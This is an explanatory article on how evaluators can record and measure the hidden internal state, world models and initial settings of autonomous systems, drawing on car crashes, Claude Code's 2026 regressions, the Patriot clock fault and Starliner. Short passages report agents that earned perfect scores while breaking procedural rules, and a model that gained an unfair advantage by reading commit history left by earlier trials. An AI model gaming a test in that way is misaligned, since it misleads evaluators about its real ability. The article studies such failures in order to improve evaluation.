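# Hidden World Models, Internal States and Initial Settings in Autonomous Systems, and How to Measure Them in an Evaluation

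## What an autonomous system holds inside and why a test misses it

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and chooses actions without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, spacecraft, air-defence batteries, warehouse robots and language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Such a system acts on its current sensor readings, the picture of the world it has built up, its memory, and values that engineers set before it started. An evaluator watching from outside cannot directly see that picture, the memory or the preset values. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for military testers, lists initial settings, world models and state spaces among the software features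 that can greatly affect performance but are "difficult to observe and measure during evaluation".

When a self-driving car fails to brake for a person crossing the road, several different faults could be responsible, and a bystander could not tell which. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (a non-profit that advises the US government), set out the possibilities soon after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software may have mistaken the person for something harmless, such as a plastic bag. It may have misjudged where the person was in relation to the roadway. It may have identified and located the person correctly but wrongly calculated that they would be out of the way before the car arrived. Or it may have got all of this right, but left the braking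 to the human driver because its designers had found that detections of this kind set off too many false alarms. A broken sensor could also produce the same behaviour. These faults need different repairs. Better image recognition would help if the car mistook a person for a bag, but not if it was designed to leave the braking to the driver.

Recalls by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, show how varied the faults can be. In May 2024 one of its cars hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the company traced the crash to software that gave the pole a low damage score and to a map that left out the hard edge of the road. If that is right, the car detected the pole but assigned it the wrong value. Three months earlier, Waymo had filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) with the National Highway Traffic Safety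 Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The public summary of that recall, *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024), says the software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. The cars had detected something to stop for, so this fault is more likely in what the software concluded or chose afterwards, though the behaviour alone can't confirm that.

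### Terms

The *internal state* of a system is everything it holds at one moment that can affect its later behaviour. For the car, this includes its estimate of where the pedestrian is, a timer counting the milliseconds since the last radar return, and a flag that records whether a human is steering. The *state space* is the set of all internal states the system could be in. The defence guidebook instead applies "state space" to the conditions outside the system that a simulation covers, such as weather and terrain, while Sparrow and colleagues combine machine status, environment and mission.

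An *initial setting* is any value fixed before a run starts that can change how the run goes. Examples include a parameter, a clock value, data left in memory, the prompt (the written instructions given to a language model) and the random seed (the number a program uses to generate its random choices). The map that Waymo's car had when it entered the alley was an initial setting. In a language-model agent, many of these values are in the *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and default settings.

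*Ground truth* means the actual situation, which the evaluator measures independently of the system under test. If a surveyor measures a pole as 40 centimetres from a car's wheel track and the car's software estimates 90, the surveyor's figure is the ground truth and the 50-centimetre difference is the car's error.

Evaluators divide a decision into three stages. *Perception* turns sensor data, such as voltages and photon counts, into a statement such as "there is a dog 12 metres ahead". *Reasoning* draws conclusions from that statement, such as that the dog will be in the lane in two seconds. *Selection* chooses the action. Sparrow and colleagues prefer "selection" to "decision" because a machine makes decisions at every stage, including whether a blur on the sensor is an object at all. People make that decision without noticing, and would say that they simply saw a dog. Military writers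 also use an older four-part scheme, the "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which covers the same stages and adds the physical action. A single neural network that turns camera images straight into steering commands may have no point at which perception stops and reasoning begins, and Sparrow and colleagues concede that they use the three stages partly for illustration.

A *black-box test* uses only the system's inputs and outputs. For example, an evaluator stages a pedestrian crossing the road and notes whether the car brakes, without examining the car's internal states.

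### Three things called a world model

A *world model* is the part of a system that represents its surroundings or predicts how they will change. Engineers use the name for three different objects that fit this definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes one problem this causes. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated frames look, while someone who trains agents by trial and reward judges it by whether the agent performs better, so their results cannot be compared. For an evaluator, the distinction matters in practice because each object needs a different check.

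Military testers such as Sparrow and colleagues use "world model" to mean the database that the perception, reasoning and selection modules read and update. Vehicles and robots built from separate modules typically have one, which lists tracked objects with their positions, speeds and labels, laid over a map. Designers decide what kinds of entry the database can hold, and the system cannot add new kinds while running. An evaluator with access can compare the entries with ground truth, but this comparison can miss some flaws. Sparrow and colleagues call a world model *incorrect* if it contradicts ground truth and *incomplete* if it lacks something that a good decision needs, and an incomplete model may still agree entirely with ground truth. Waymo's map of the alley, with its missing road edge, seems to have been incomplete.

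In machine learning the term more often means a learned predictor of what follows an action. Given *h*, everything the agent has observed and done so far, and *a*, an action it might take now, the predictor gives *p*(*o* | *h*, *a*), the probability of each possible next observation *o*. A planner can use such a model to compare several actions before the machine takes any of them. Zhu's examples include PlaNet and Dreamer, which learn a compressed description of the scene and predict how that description changes, and MuZero, which combines a learned predictor with a search through possible moves. Some web-browsing agents, such as WebDreamer, also plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. Video generators predict too, but many of them train on footage with no record of the actions taken. Zhu points out that such a predictor averages over the actions in its data, which limits its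 use for control. Evaluators can check any predictor by comparing its forecasts with what then happens.

The third object is a representation of the present situation that nobody designed. A neural network may develop one in its internal activity because it helps with the training task. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses the best-known case, a network that learned to continue sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a fairly simple mapping from the network's internal activity to the state of the board. Others have looked for representations of real geography inside language models. Language models and the agents that run on them have no database of objects unless a harness adds one, so an evaluator has to look for their picture of the world in this internal activity, where there is no list of entries to read. Zhu cautions that a learned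 representation is not the true state of the environment and need not correspond to it item by item.

A system's representation of the present and its prediction of the future can fail separately. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) calls these two parts "state" and "dynamics". *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) gives examples of the first kind of failure, such as encoding two colours identically or confusing an object's size with its speed. Any forecast then starts from a false picture. Another system may represent the present correctly but extrapolate badly. The appearance of a model's output is a poor guide to either, because a model can infer the compact state that a decision requires and still produce ugly images (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026).

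One machine may contain all three. A driverless car can keep a list of tracked objects, forecast their motion with a learned predictor, and label them with a neural network. The network's activity can carry information that never reaches the list, so an evaluator who reads only the list will miss it.

### Why nobody can test every state

Suppose the car's database tracks twenty objects and labels each one as a pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or debris. Two objects can be labeled in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, and twenty can be labeled in 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that ran 1,000 of these combinations every second would need about 35 years to get through them all. With ten objects it would need less than eighteen minutes, and with thirty it would need about 37 million years. A single extra yes-or-no flag would double each of these figures. Labels are also only a small part of what the car holds,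 which includes positions, speeds, confidence values, timers and a planned route.

Conditions outside the car multiply the number again. The defence guidebook lists weather, terrain, background traffic, adversaries and teammates, and puts the possible combinations of conditions and scenarios in the billions to trillions. The system can be in any of a great many internal states when it encounters any one of these combinations.

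For the car, it matters a great deal which object carries which label. Counting only how many objects carry each label would leave only 1,771 cases for twenty objects, and the simulator would finish in two seconds, but it would treat an object labelled "debris" in the lane the same as one on the verge. Testers of ordinary machines often group cases together in this way. An anti-lock brake compares an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold, so an engineer can use a few trials on either side of the threshold to predict how the brake will behave at other readings. Sparrow and colleagues accept that such systems pose no new problem, but add that autonomous systems respond to changes in their inputs in a highly nonlinear way. A small change can produce a large difference in behaviour, so a pass in one state is weak evidence about the state next to it. Design of experiments, the standard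 statistical method for choosing a few informative test points, cannot guarantee adequate coverage of a space like that.

### Why good results are not enough

Sparrow and colleagues concluded from this that mission-level performance measures and black-box tests cannot, by themselves, establish that a system's decisions are dependable. A mission-level measure records whether the job got done, for instance whether the vehicle arrived or the radar found the target. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) wrote a little more cautiously in a companion paper from the same institute, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, that observed performance in limited test scenarios will not, in general, be sufficient.

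Testing a random sample of cases is not an adequate substitute for testing them all, because nobody knows how often each combination of circumstances and internal state will come up in service. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them, almost regardless of the size of the electorate, but only by drawing from the population that will actually vote. The tester of an autonomous system has no equivalent population to draw from. Sparrow and colleagues hold that the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown even when no adversary is trying to produce the awkward cases.

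Suppose, for example, that a car fails in one particular combination, which turns up on average once in 100,000 draws from the tester's simulator. After 10,000 simulated runs, the tester has about a 90 per cent chance of having seen no failures. If the same combination turns up once in 100 trips in the city where the cars are used, they will fail on about one trip in 100 despite a perfect test record. The test statistics were correct for the simulator, where the combination is 1,000 times rarer than in the city.

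Even if testers knew the distribution, rare disasters would still be a problem. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million independent runs without a failure. Sparrow and colleagues mention that defence authorities already require limits of one in a million or one in ten million for systems that contain explosives, and that they rely on analysis to meet these limits because testing to such figures is infeasible. Systems that keep learning after delivery are even harder to test, because it is difficult to predict which states they will be able to reach.

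The argument assumes that the distributions are unknown, and the strength of that assumption depends on the system. It is weakest for a taxi fleet that covers the same streets every day and logs what it encounters, and strongest for a weapon that will face an enemy nobody has fought yet. Even the taxi company knows the distribution of streets better than the distribution of its cars' internal states, which depends on each car's history and changes with every software update.

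A driving examiner can license a human after watching them drive for less than an hour, without inspecting anything inside their head. Two remarks by Sparrow and colleagues suggest why such a test is not enough for a machine. First, conventional testing leaves many failure modes to the operator's training and common sense, which a machine lacks unless somebody has built it in and checked it. Second, machines with the same design and training tend to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time, so a fault can affect many more vehicles than one bad driver would. The recall over the Phoenix pole covered up to 672 vehicles (NHTSA, 2024).

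*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, earned a perfect score on the τ² benchmark, which checks whether the final contents of a database and the agent's last message are correct. In 48 of those runs (83 per cent), the agent broke at least one procedural rule. Some breaches were slight, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, while others were more serious, such as skipping a required tool and so risking a wrong calculation. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes a "lucky pass" in which an agent made irrelevant searches for eight turns before finding the answer by chance. It received full marks for the task but 0.38 for its process. Both studies examined visible steps, so their evidence about hidden state is indirect. Still, a final score that misses faults in visible steps is unlikely to reveal what the agent holds inside.

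Looking inside a system does not shrink its state space, so the 2018 papers are less convincing if read as promising that internal access solves the problem. Sparrow and colleagues expect exhaustive coverage to remain infeasible even with full access to the code. But access does make each test more informative. An evaluator who can see that a car braked because it identified a pedestrian, and not because a shadow fell across the road, has learned something that applies to other crossings. Sparrow and colleagues would combine such evidence with simulation and analysis in a structured argument that the system is dependable, as safety engineers already do for medical devices and aircraft.

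Such evidence is difficult to get. Two different internal states can give the same outputs, sometimes under every possible test. Even when an evaluator can reach the contents, they may not be in human terms. Haugh and colleagues note that it takes many tricky steps to get from a table of weights from layer 17 of a network to the statement that it recognises cats by their ears and colouring. The developer may also decline to share the data, and the Department of Defense warns its testers to expect vendors to call key data proprietary. Measurement also takes computing time, so on a machine that has to react within milliseconds, recording can change the behaviour that the evaluator set out to record.

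## Recording the initial settings and the state carried over from earlier use

An evaluator who cannot see inside a system can still record much of its state before a run, such as the parameters its engineers chose, the map someone loaded, and the time it has been switched on, as shown by a counter. These values are easy to collect, and without them nobody can tell afterwards whether two runs tested the same system. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes an attempt to reconcile two published scores, about ten points apart, for what was nominally one model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The scores came from different harnesses, and the maintainers of one harness had since changed its version labels. After an afternoon of reading, the two researchers still could not decide which score to cite.

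Before a run, the evaluator records every setting and stored value that could affect it, including those that nobody changed. The evaluator then either clears anything the system has kept from earlier use or ages the system on purpose, by leaving it switched on, idle or full of old data until it resembles one in service. Finally, the evaluator checks that the build under test is the one people use.

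### What goes into the record

A record that lists only the settings somebody changed is incomplete, because defaults change too. Two defaults changed in 2026 in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a release of 1 July that started a 60-second timer when the agent asked its user for input, and let the agent continue without an answer when the time ran out. Anthropic documented the timer only afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, a release of 18 September made the agent read a file called AGENTS.md in any project that had no CLAUDE.md file. In such a project, an AGENTS.md file that the agent had previously ignored would have become part of its instructions. With automatic updates on, either change could have taken effect between one day's runs and the next without the evaluator changing any settings.

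Like defaults, names are unstable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that companies silently redirect a model's public name to a newer version, so the record needs the date of the run as well as the name. The label on a container image (the packaged software environment in which an agent works) can also be moved to new contents, so the record needs the image's digest, a fingerprint that is computed from the contents and can't be moved to others. None of the eight agent benchmark papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined gave a digest. The record should also name the company that runs the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that two providers may serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance if one accepts shorter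 inputs or stores the model's weights with fewer digits.

A record for a warehouse robot might look like this, with invented values:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software build | Release 4.2.1, with its hash; same hash read from a robot in service |
| Firmware | Laser scanner 2.8, motor controller 1.14 |
| Stand-in parts | Lift controller simulated; configuration file dated 3 May |
| Map | Version 31, surveyed 2 May; 14 obstacles added by the robot since |
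| Calibration | Camera sits 12 mm left of scanner; measured 6 May |
| Thresholds | Person-detection confidence 0.60 (default); stopping distance 1.5 m (default 2.0 m) |
| Clock | Set from site time server at 08:59; 4 ms from reference |
| Time since restart | 71 hours |
| Memory carried over | 212 tracked objects, 9 of them unseen for over an hour; one wheel-slip warning |
| Random seed | 1187 (route planner) |
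| Resources | Battery 64% charged; log disk 81% full |

For a language-model agent, several entries below follow a template that Moghadasi and Ghaderi published:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task set | Name, version, number of tasks, version of the grading code |
| Model | Public name, provider, date of run |
| Harness | Name and version; automatic updates off |
| System prompt | Full text saved, with its hash |
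| Instruction and memory files | Names and hashes of every file the agent reads at the start |
| Reasoning effort | High, set explicitly (harness default: medium) |
| Sampling | Temperature 0; limit of 4,096 output tokens; no seed available; one attempt per task |
| Tools and limits | Command line, file editor, submit; 50 steps |
| Environment | Container digest; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, process killed at 12 GB |
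| Session | Resumed after 75 minutes idle; 38 earlier turns; earlier reasoning still present |
| Unanswered questions | Agent continues after 60 seconds |
| Safeguards | On |

The memory entry has two numbers because a process can briefly need more than its guaranteed share. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, resource limits alone moved scores on one benchmark by six percentage points. The session entry is an addition to the published template, which covers the harness, sampling settings, cost and failures, but not reasoning effort or what an agent carries over from earlier turns.

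Few published results come with such a record. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked about 100,000 reported results covering 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside parties had filled in 16.6 per cent of these fields and the developers none. The audit draws on a community database, so some of the missing values may exist in the original reports. However, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found similar gaps when they checked papers and their code repositories directly. In their small audit, which had a single scorer, every gap was an omission rather than a false statement. They conclude that the harness should write the record automatically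 at the end of each run, and they patched two open-source agents to do this with about 30 lines each.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributed the decline to three changes in the harness. The model and its API had not changed, so an evaluator who tested the model directly would have found no decline.

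On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. The new default lasted until 7 April. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort produced "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits, which the company judged a worthwhile tradeoff. Users disagreed, but most stayed on the default even though Anthropic made the setting easier to find. A record that read "Claude Code, Opus 4.6, default effort" would have been the same on 3 March and 5 March, even though the system behaved differently on those dates.

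The fault that began on 26 March was in the agent's memory. The harness normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. Anthropic added code to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and quicker. A bug made the code clear it on every turn for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less information about what it had been trying to do, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

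The bug lasted 15 days, until 10 April. The change that caused it had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Tests could trigger the bug only if a session sat idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff therefore missed it even when they tried the public build, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

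On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write at length. To limit this, the company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. It told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic withdrew the limit after four days. Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no decline on the evaluations the company chose. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Testing each change separately can miss that kind of harm.

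The 3 per cent figure covers one instruction on one evaluation, which Anthropic did not name, so it doesn't measure the whole decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47 per cent drop in code quality. That figure combined defects, security problems and task completion across the team's own work, and nobody outside the firm can say how much of the drop came from the three changes. A user, Stella Laurenzo, provided more detailed evidence by analysing 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Laurenzo found the agent increasingly edited code without reading it first. These sessions came from real work and could run long and sit idle, which Anthropic's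 tests apparently did not.

Anthropic's remedies include having more staff use the exact public build and testing every system prompt change on a broad set of evaluations for each model. An outside evaluator can do a simpler version of the first by comparing the version number or hash of the tested copy with that of a deployed copy. A dated copy of the system prompt is also worth saving. InfoQ reports that one user found the length instructions still present after Anthropic had announced their removal, and a saved copy would settle such a dispute.

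When a model runs on a company's servers, the evaluator has no file to hash. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests running a small set of questions first and comparing the score with published ones. This will catch a badly broken installation but little else. On 100 questions that a model answers correctly 70 per cent of the time, chance alone moves the score by four or five points in either direction, so the evaluator could not tell a 3 per cent drop from chance. The evaluator also cannot require identical answers on two occasions, because outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero.

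### Clearing old state, or letting it build up

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises testers to start every trial from a clean environment. Leftover files and cached data can make several trials fail together for a reason unrelated to the agent, or can help the agent pass. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier trials.

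But a clean start also removes the carried-over state that some faults depend on. If every trial of Claude Code opens a new session, the trials will never reveal a bug that appears only in sessions resumed after an hour. An evaluator therefore needs some runs that start clean, to compare versions fairly, and some that start from a system with earlier use. The record should show which is which. How much earlier use to include depends on how people use the system, and designers can be badly wrong about that.

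### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a timing error that grew while the battery stayed switched on.

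After a Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should be at the next look and processed radar returns only from a window around that point, called the range gate. A return inside the window confirmed that the object was a Scud. The prediction used the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. Each tick lost less than a ten-millionth of a second, but over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours the loss came to about a third of a second.

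GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At that speed, the last figure would be 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the window had shifted by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

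Rounding by itself does not explain the failure, as Skeel noticed. The computer needed only the time between two radar pulses. If the software converts both times with the same slightly small value of 0.1, the errors almost cancel. For pulses at times *T*₁ and *T*₂ it gets (*T*₂ − *T*₁) × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is wrong by one part in a million of a very short interval. But programmers had modified the 20-year-old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one of their changes was a more accurate conversion routine. The program needed it in about half a dozen places and they did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract a rounded time from an accurate one:

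*T*₂ − *T*₁ × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + *T*₁ × 2⁻²⁰

The extra term depends on how long the system has been running. With *T*₁ at 360,000 seconds (100 hours), it is 0.3433 seconds, so the computer would have treated two pulses one second apart as 1.3433 seconds apart and placed the window too far along the missile's path. Tested alone, the new routine would have been more accurate than the old one, as intended.

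On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, Israeli crews warned the Army that the window on their Patriots had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. They had measured this with data recorders, which American commanders had decided not to use for fear that the devices might shut the system down. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to work out this limit. They assumed that no other users ran a battery for eight hours or more at a time, because the designers had meant it to operate for only a few hours in one place. On 21 February, the Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting a battery took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

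A restart would have put the window back in the right place, but it might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions that other critics doubted that Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. A United Launch Alliance (ULA) Atlas V rocket released it on a path short of a stable orbit. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), the capsule was due to fire its engines 31 minutes into the flight to enter orbit, but it did not.

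The capsule had copied the mission time from the rocket's computer. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time only in the final part of the countdown, but a coding error made the capsule copy the time before then. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the capsule's timer was wrong by 11 hours. The time for the engine firing had long passed according to the timer, so the software skipped it. Ground controllers had trouble getting a radio link, and by the time they commanded the firing themselves, the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the International Space Station. It landed two days after launch.

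The software that decided when to fire the engines worked as its designers intended, given the clock reading it received. It would have passed a test with a correct clock, and something close to that seems to have happened. Boeing's engineers had divided the mission into segments and tested each one. A test that begins partway through a flight needs a starting clock value, and the testers presumably supplied a sensible one.

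One test did include the handover from the rocket. Boeing sent flight computers to ULA's site in Denver for a joint simulation of the launch. The simulation included the wrong value, but it ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, before any of the manoeuvres that depended on the timer. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, says that a run a few minutes longer would have shown the missed firing. The later test segments included the engine firing, but not the wrong value.

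The missed firing prompted engineers to review the rest of the software while the capsule was still in orbit, and they found a different kind of fault. Starliner's service module, which carries its thrusters, separates from the crew capsule before re-entry. The software lacked the correct map of thrusters and valves for steering the module away afterwards, so the module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Boeing had tested this software with an emulator, a simulated thruster controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for engine tests. The emulator also had the wrong map. With the real controller back in the laboratory, engineers repeated the sequence, found the fault and sent up a correction before the capsule came home. The robot's record above has a line for stand-in parts because even a test of exactly the right software can miss a fault if a stand-in differs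 from the real part.

### What longer tests cost

The faults at Dhahran, on Starliner and in Claude Code's idle sessions each depended on a value that the system had acquired earlier, from its own running time, from another machine or after a pause. A test that starts from a fresh or hand-set state cannot find such a fault unless the tester already suspects the value and sets it as the system would have inherited it. Setting a Patriot's clock forward to 100 hours would have exposed the shift within minutes, but somebody would have had to think of the clock. Mulholland says that Boeing's team had not recognised how much depended on Starliner's timer. A long run from a real starting point does not require the tester to guess which value will go wrong.

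The main drawback of long test runs is the time and equipment they require. A single simulated run from Starliner's launch to its docking takes more than 25 hours. The Army modified the Patriot software six times during the conflict, and a 100-hour endurance run for each version would have occupied a battery for 25 days in total, while crews waited for the corrections. Such a run can also take up scarce hardware, as the absence of Starliner's thruster controller showed. For a language-model agent, the equipment is cheap and many sessions can sit idle at once, but each batch of tests still takes an hour longer, which discourages engineers from running the tests after every change.

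Boeing's alternative turned out to be more expensive. The company set aside $410 million for a second uncrewed flight, according to IPS News. Mulholland denied that Boeing had divided up the tests to save money, saying the team thought it was more logical. He told Aerospace America, a trade magazine, that the practice was not unique to Boeing. The joint review with NASA ended with 80 recommendations, and Via Satellite (2020) counted 21 about testing and simulation. Boeing now promises a run from launch to docking and another from undocking to landing before every flight, in addition to the shorter tests. Keeping both makes sense, because short tests can cover many more situations in the time a 25-hour run takes to follow one path through the mission.

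Evaluators can avoid some of the long test runs. Starliner's joint simulation needed to continue only as far as the first engine firing. For each value that a system inherits, an evaluator can find the first action that depends on it and run at least one unbroken test from when the system acquires the value to when it acts on it. For slow changes such as the Patriot's, a team can save the full contents of memory at the end of one long run and start many shorter tests from that copy. The copy goes out of date when the software changes, but it includes values that nobody would have thought to set by hand.

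Evaluators should then give the system's operators the longest running time tested, as a number. The Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot after the Gulf War. If a message in February 1991 had given the limit as 20 hours, the crew at Dhahran would have known that their battery was more than three days past it.

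## Measuring how much the settings change the result

A full record of the settings lets an evaluator repeat a test, but to learn how the system would score with other settings, the evaluator has to change them and test again. Researchers often don't repeat a test even with the same settings. Most papers on language-model agents report a score from a single run of each task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus.

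### What to hold fixed and what to vary

Whether to fix a setting, draw it at random or test several values separately depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose a company is about to put warehouse robots into service. Every robot will run the same software release, so the evaluator holds the release fixed. Starting position, battery charge and time since restart will differ from job to job, so the evaluator draws these at random from the range that the robots will meet. Each warehouse can choose the stopping distance, so the evaluator tests several values and reports each result separately, because an average over several distances would not describe any robot in use.

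The random seed for training a neural network may need to be either fixed or sampled. If the company has trained one network and will copy it to every robot, the seed is fixed. A researcher who recommends the training method to others has to sample several seeds, because anyone who follows the advice will get a different network.

Settings can also interact, as the prompt changes in Claude Code did. Suppose a robot completes 96 per cent of its jobs by default, 95 per cent with an old map and 95 per cent with a nearly full disk, but only 70 per cent with both. An evaluator who changes one setting at a time will miss the drop to 70 per cent. Testing every combination takes four conditions for two settings with two values each, but 1,024 for ten such settings. A reasonable compromise is to test every combination of the few settings that seem likely to affect each other and set the rest at random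 for each run.

### Five seeds and 500 runs

Scores vary between runs even when the settings stay the same. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. An evaluator who does not separate this variation from differences between settings may credit a setting for a score that was due to chance.

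Suppose a team trains a robot's network with five different seeds and tests each network 100 times. The networks succeed in 90, 88, 52, 91 and 86 per cent of runs, a mean of 81.4 per cent. The standard error of that mean, the typical size of its chance error, depends on what the team counts as one observation. If the team counts the 500 runs as independent observations, the standard error is √(0.814 × 0.186 / 500) = 0.017, or 1.7 points. If it counts each seed as one observation, it divides the standard deviation of the five scores, 16.5 points, by √5 to get 7.4 points.

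| Claim | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These five networks succeed this often on average | 81.4% | 1.7 points |
| Networks trained this way succeed this often on average | 81.4% | 7.4 points |
| The first network, which the company will ship, succeeds this often | 90% | 3.0 points |

The 1.7 figure (strictly 1.6, if the calculation uses each network's own success rate) suits a company that will deploy exactly these five networks in equal numbers. It is wrong for a claim about the training method, because all 100 runs of a network share the effects of its seed. An estimate for the one network that the company ships should use only that network's 100 runs.

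Even a standard error of 7.4 points makes the results look more regular than they are. The usual 95 per cent interval for a mean of five values would extend from about 61 to 102 per cent, but a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Four scores near 89 and one at 52 do not follow the bell curve that this interval assumes, so the team should publish all five.

With *k* seeds and *n* runs of each, the standard error has two parts:

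(standard error)² = σ²(between) / *k* + σ²(within) / (*kn*)

The first σ² is the variance of the networks' true success rates, and the second is the variance of single runs around them. In the example, the five scores have a variance of about 274 square points. Chance within each network accounts for about 13 of these, which leaves about 261 for differences between seeds, a standard deviation of about 16 points. Running the same networks more times shrinks only the second term, so ten times as many runs would lower the standard error from 7.4 to 7.2 points. Keeping the total at 500 runs but spreading them over 20 seeds would lower it to about 4 points, if the new seeds varied as much as the old ones.

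The same problem arises with test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set they represent, and shows that the two need different estimates of uncertainty. It favours mixed models, which estimate variation between and within groups together. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that defence testers use these models to account for day-to-day variation in results.

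### Networks that differ only in their seed

The five scores above are invented, but real networks can differ even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

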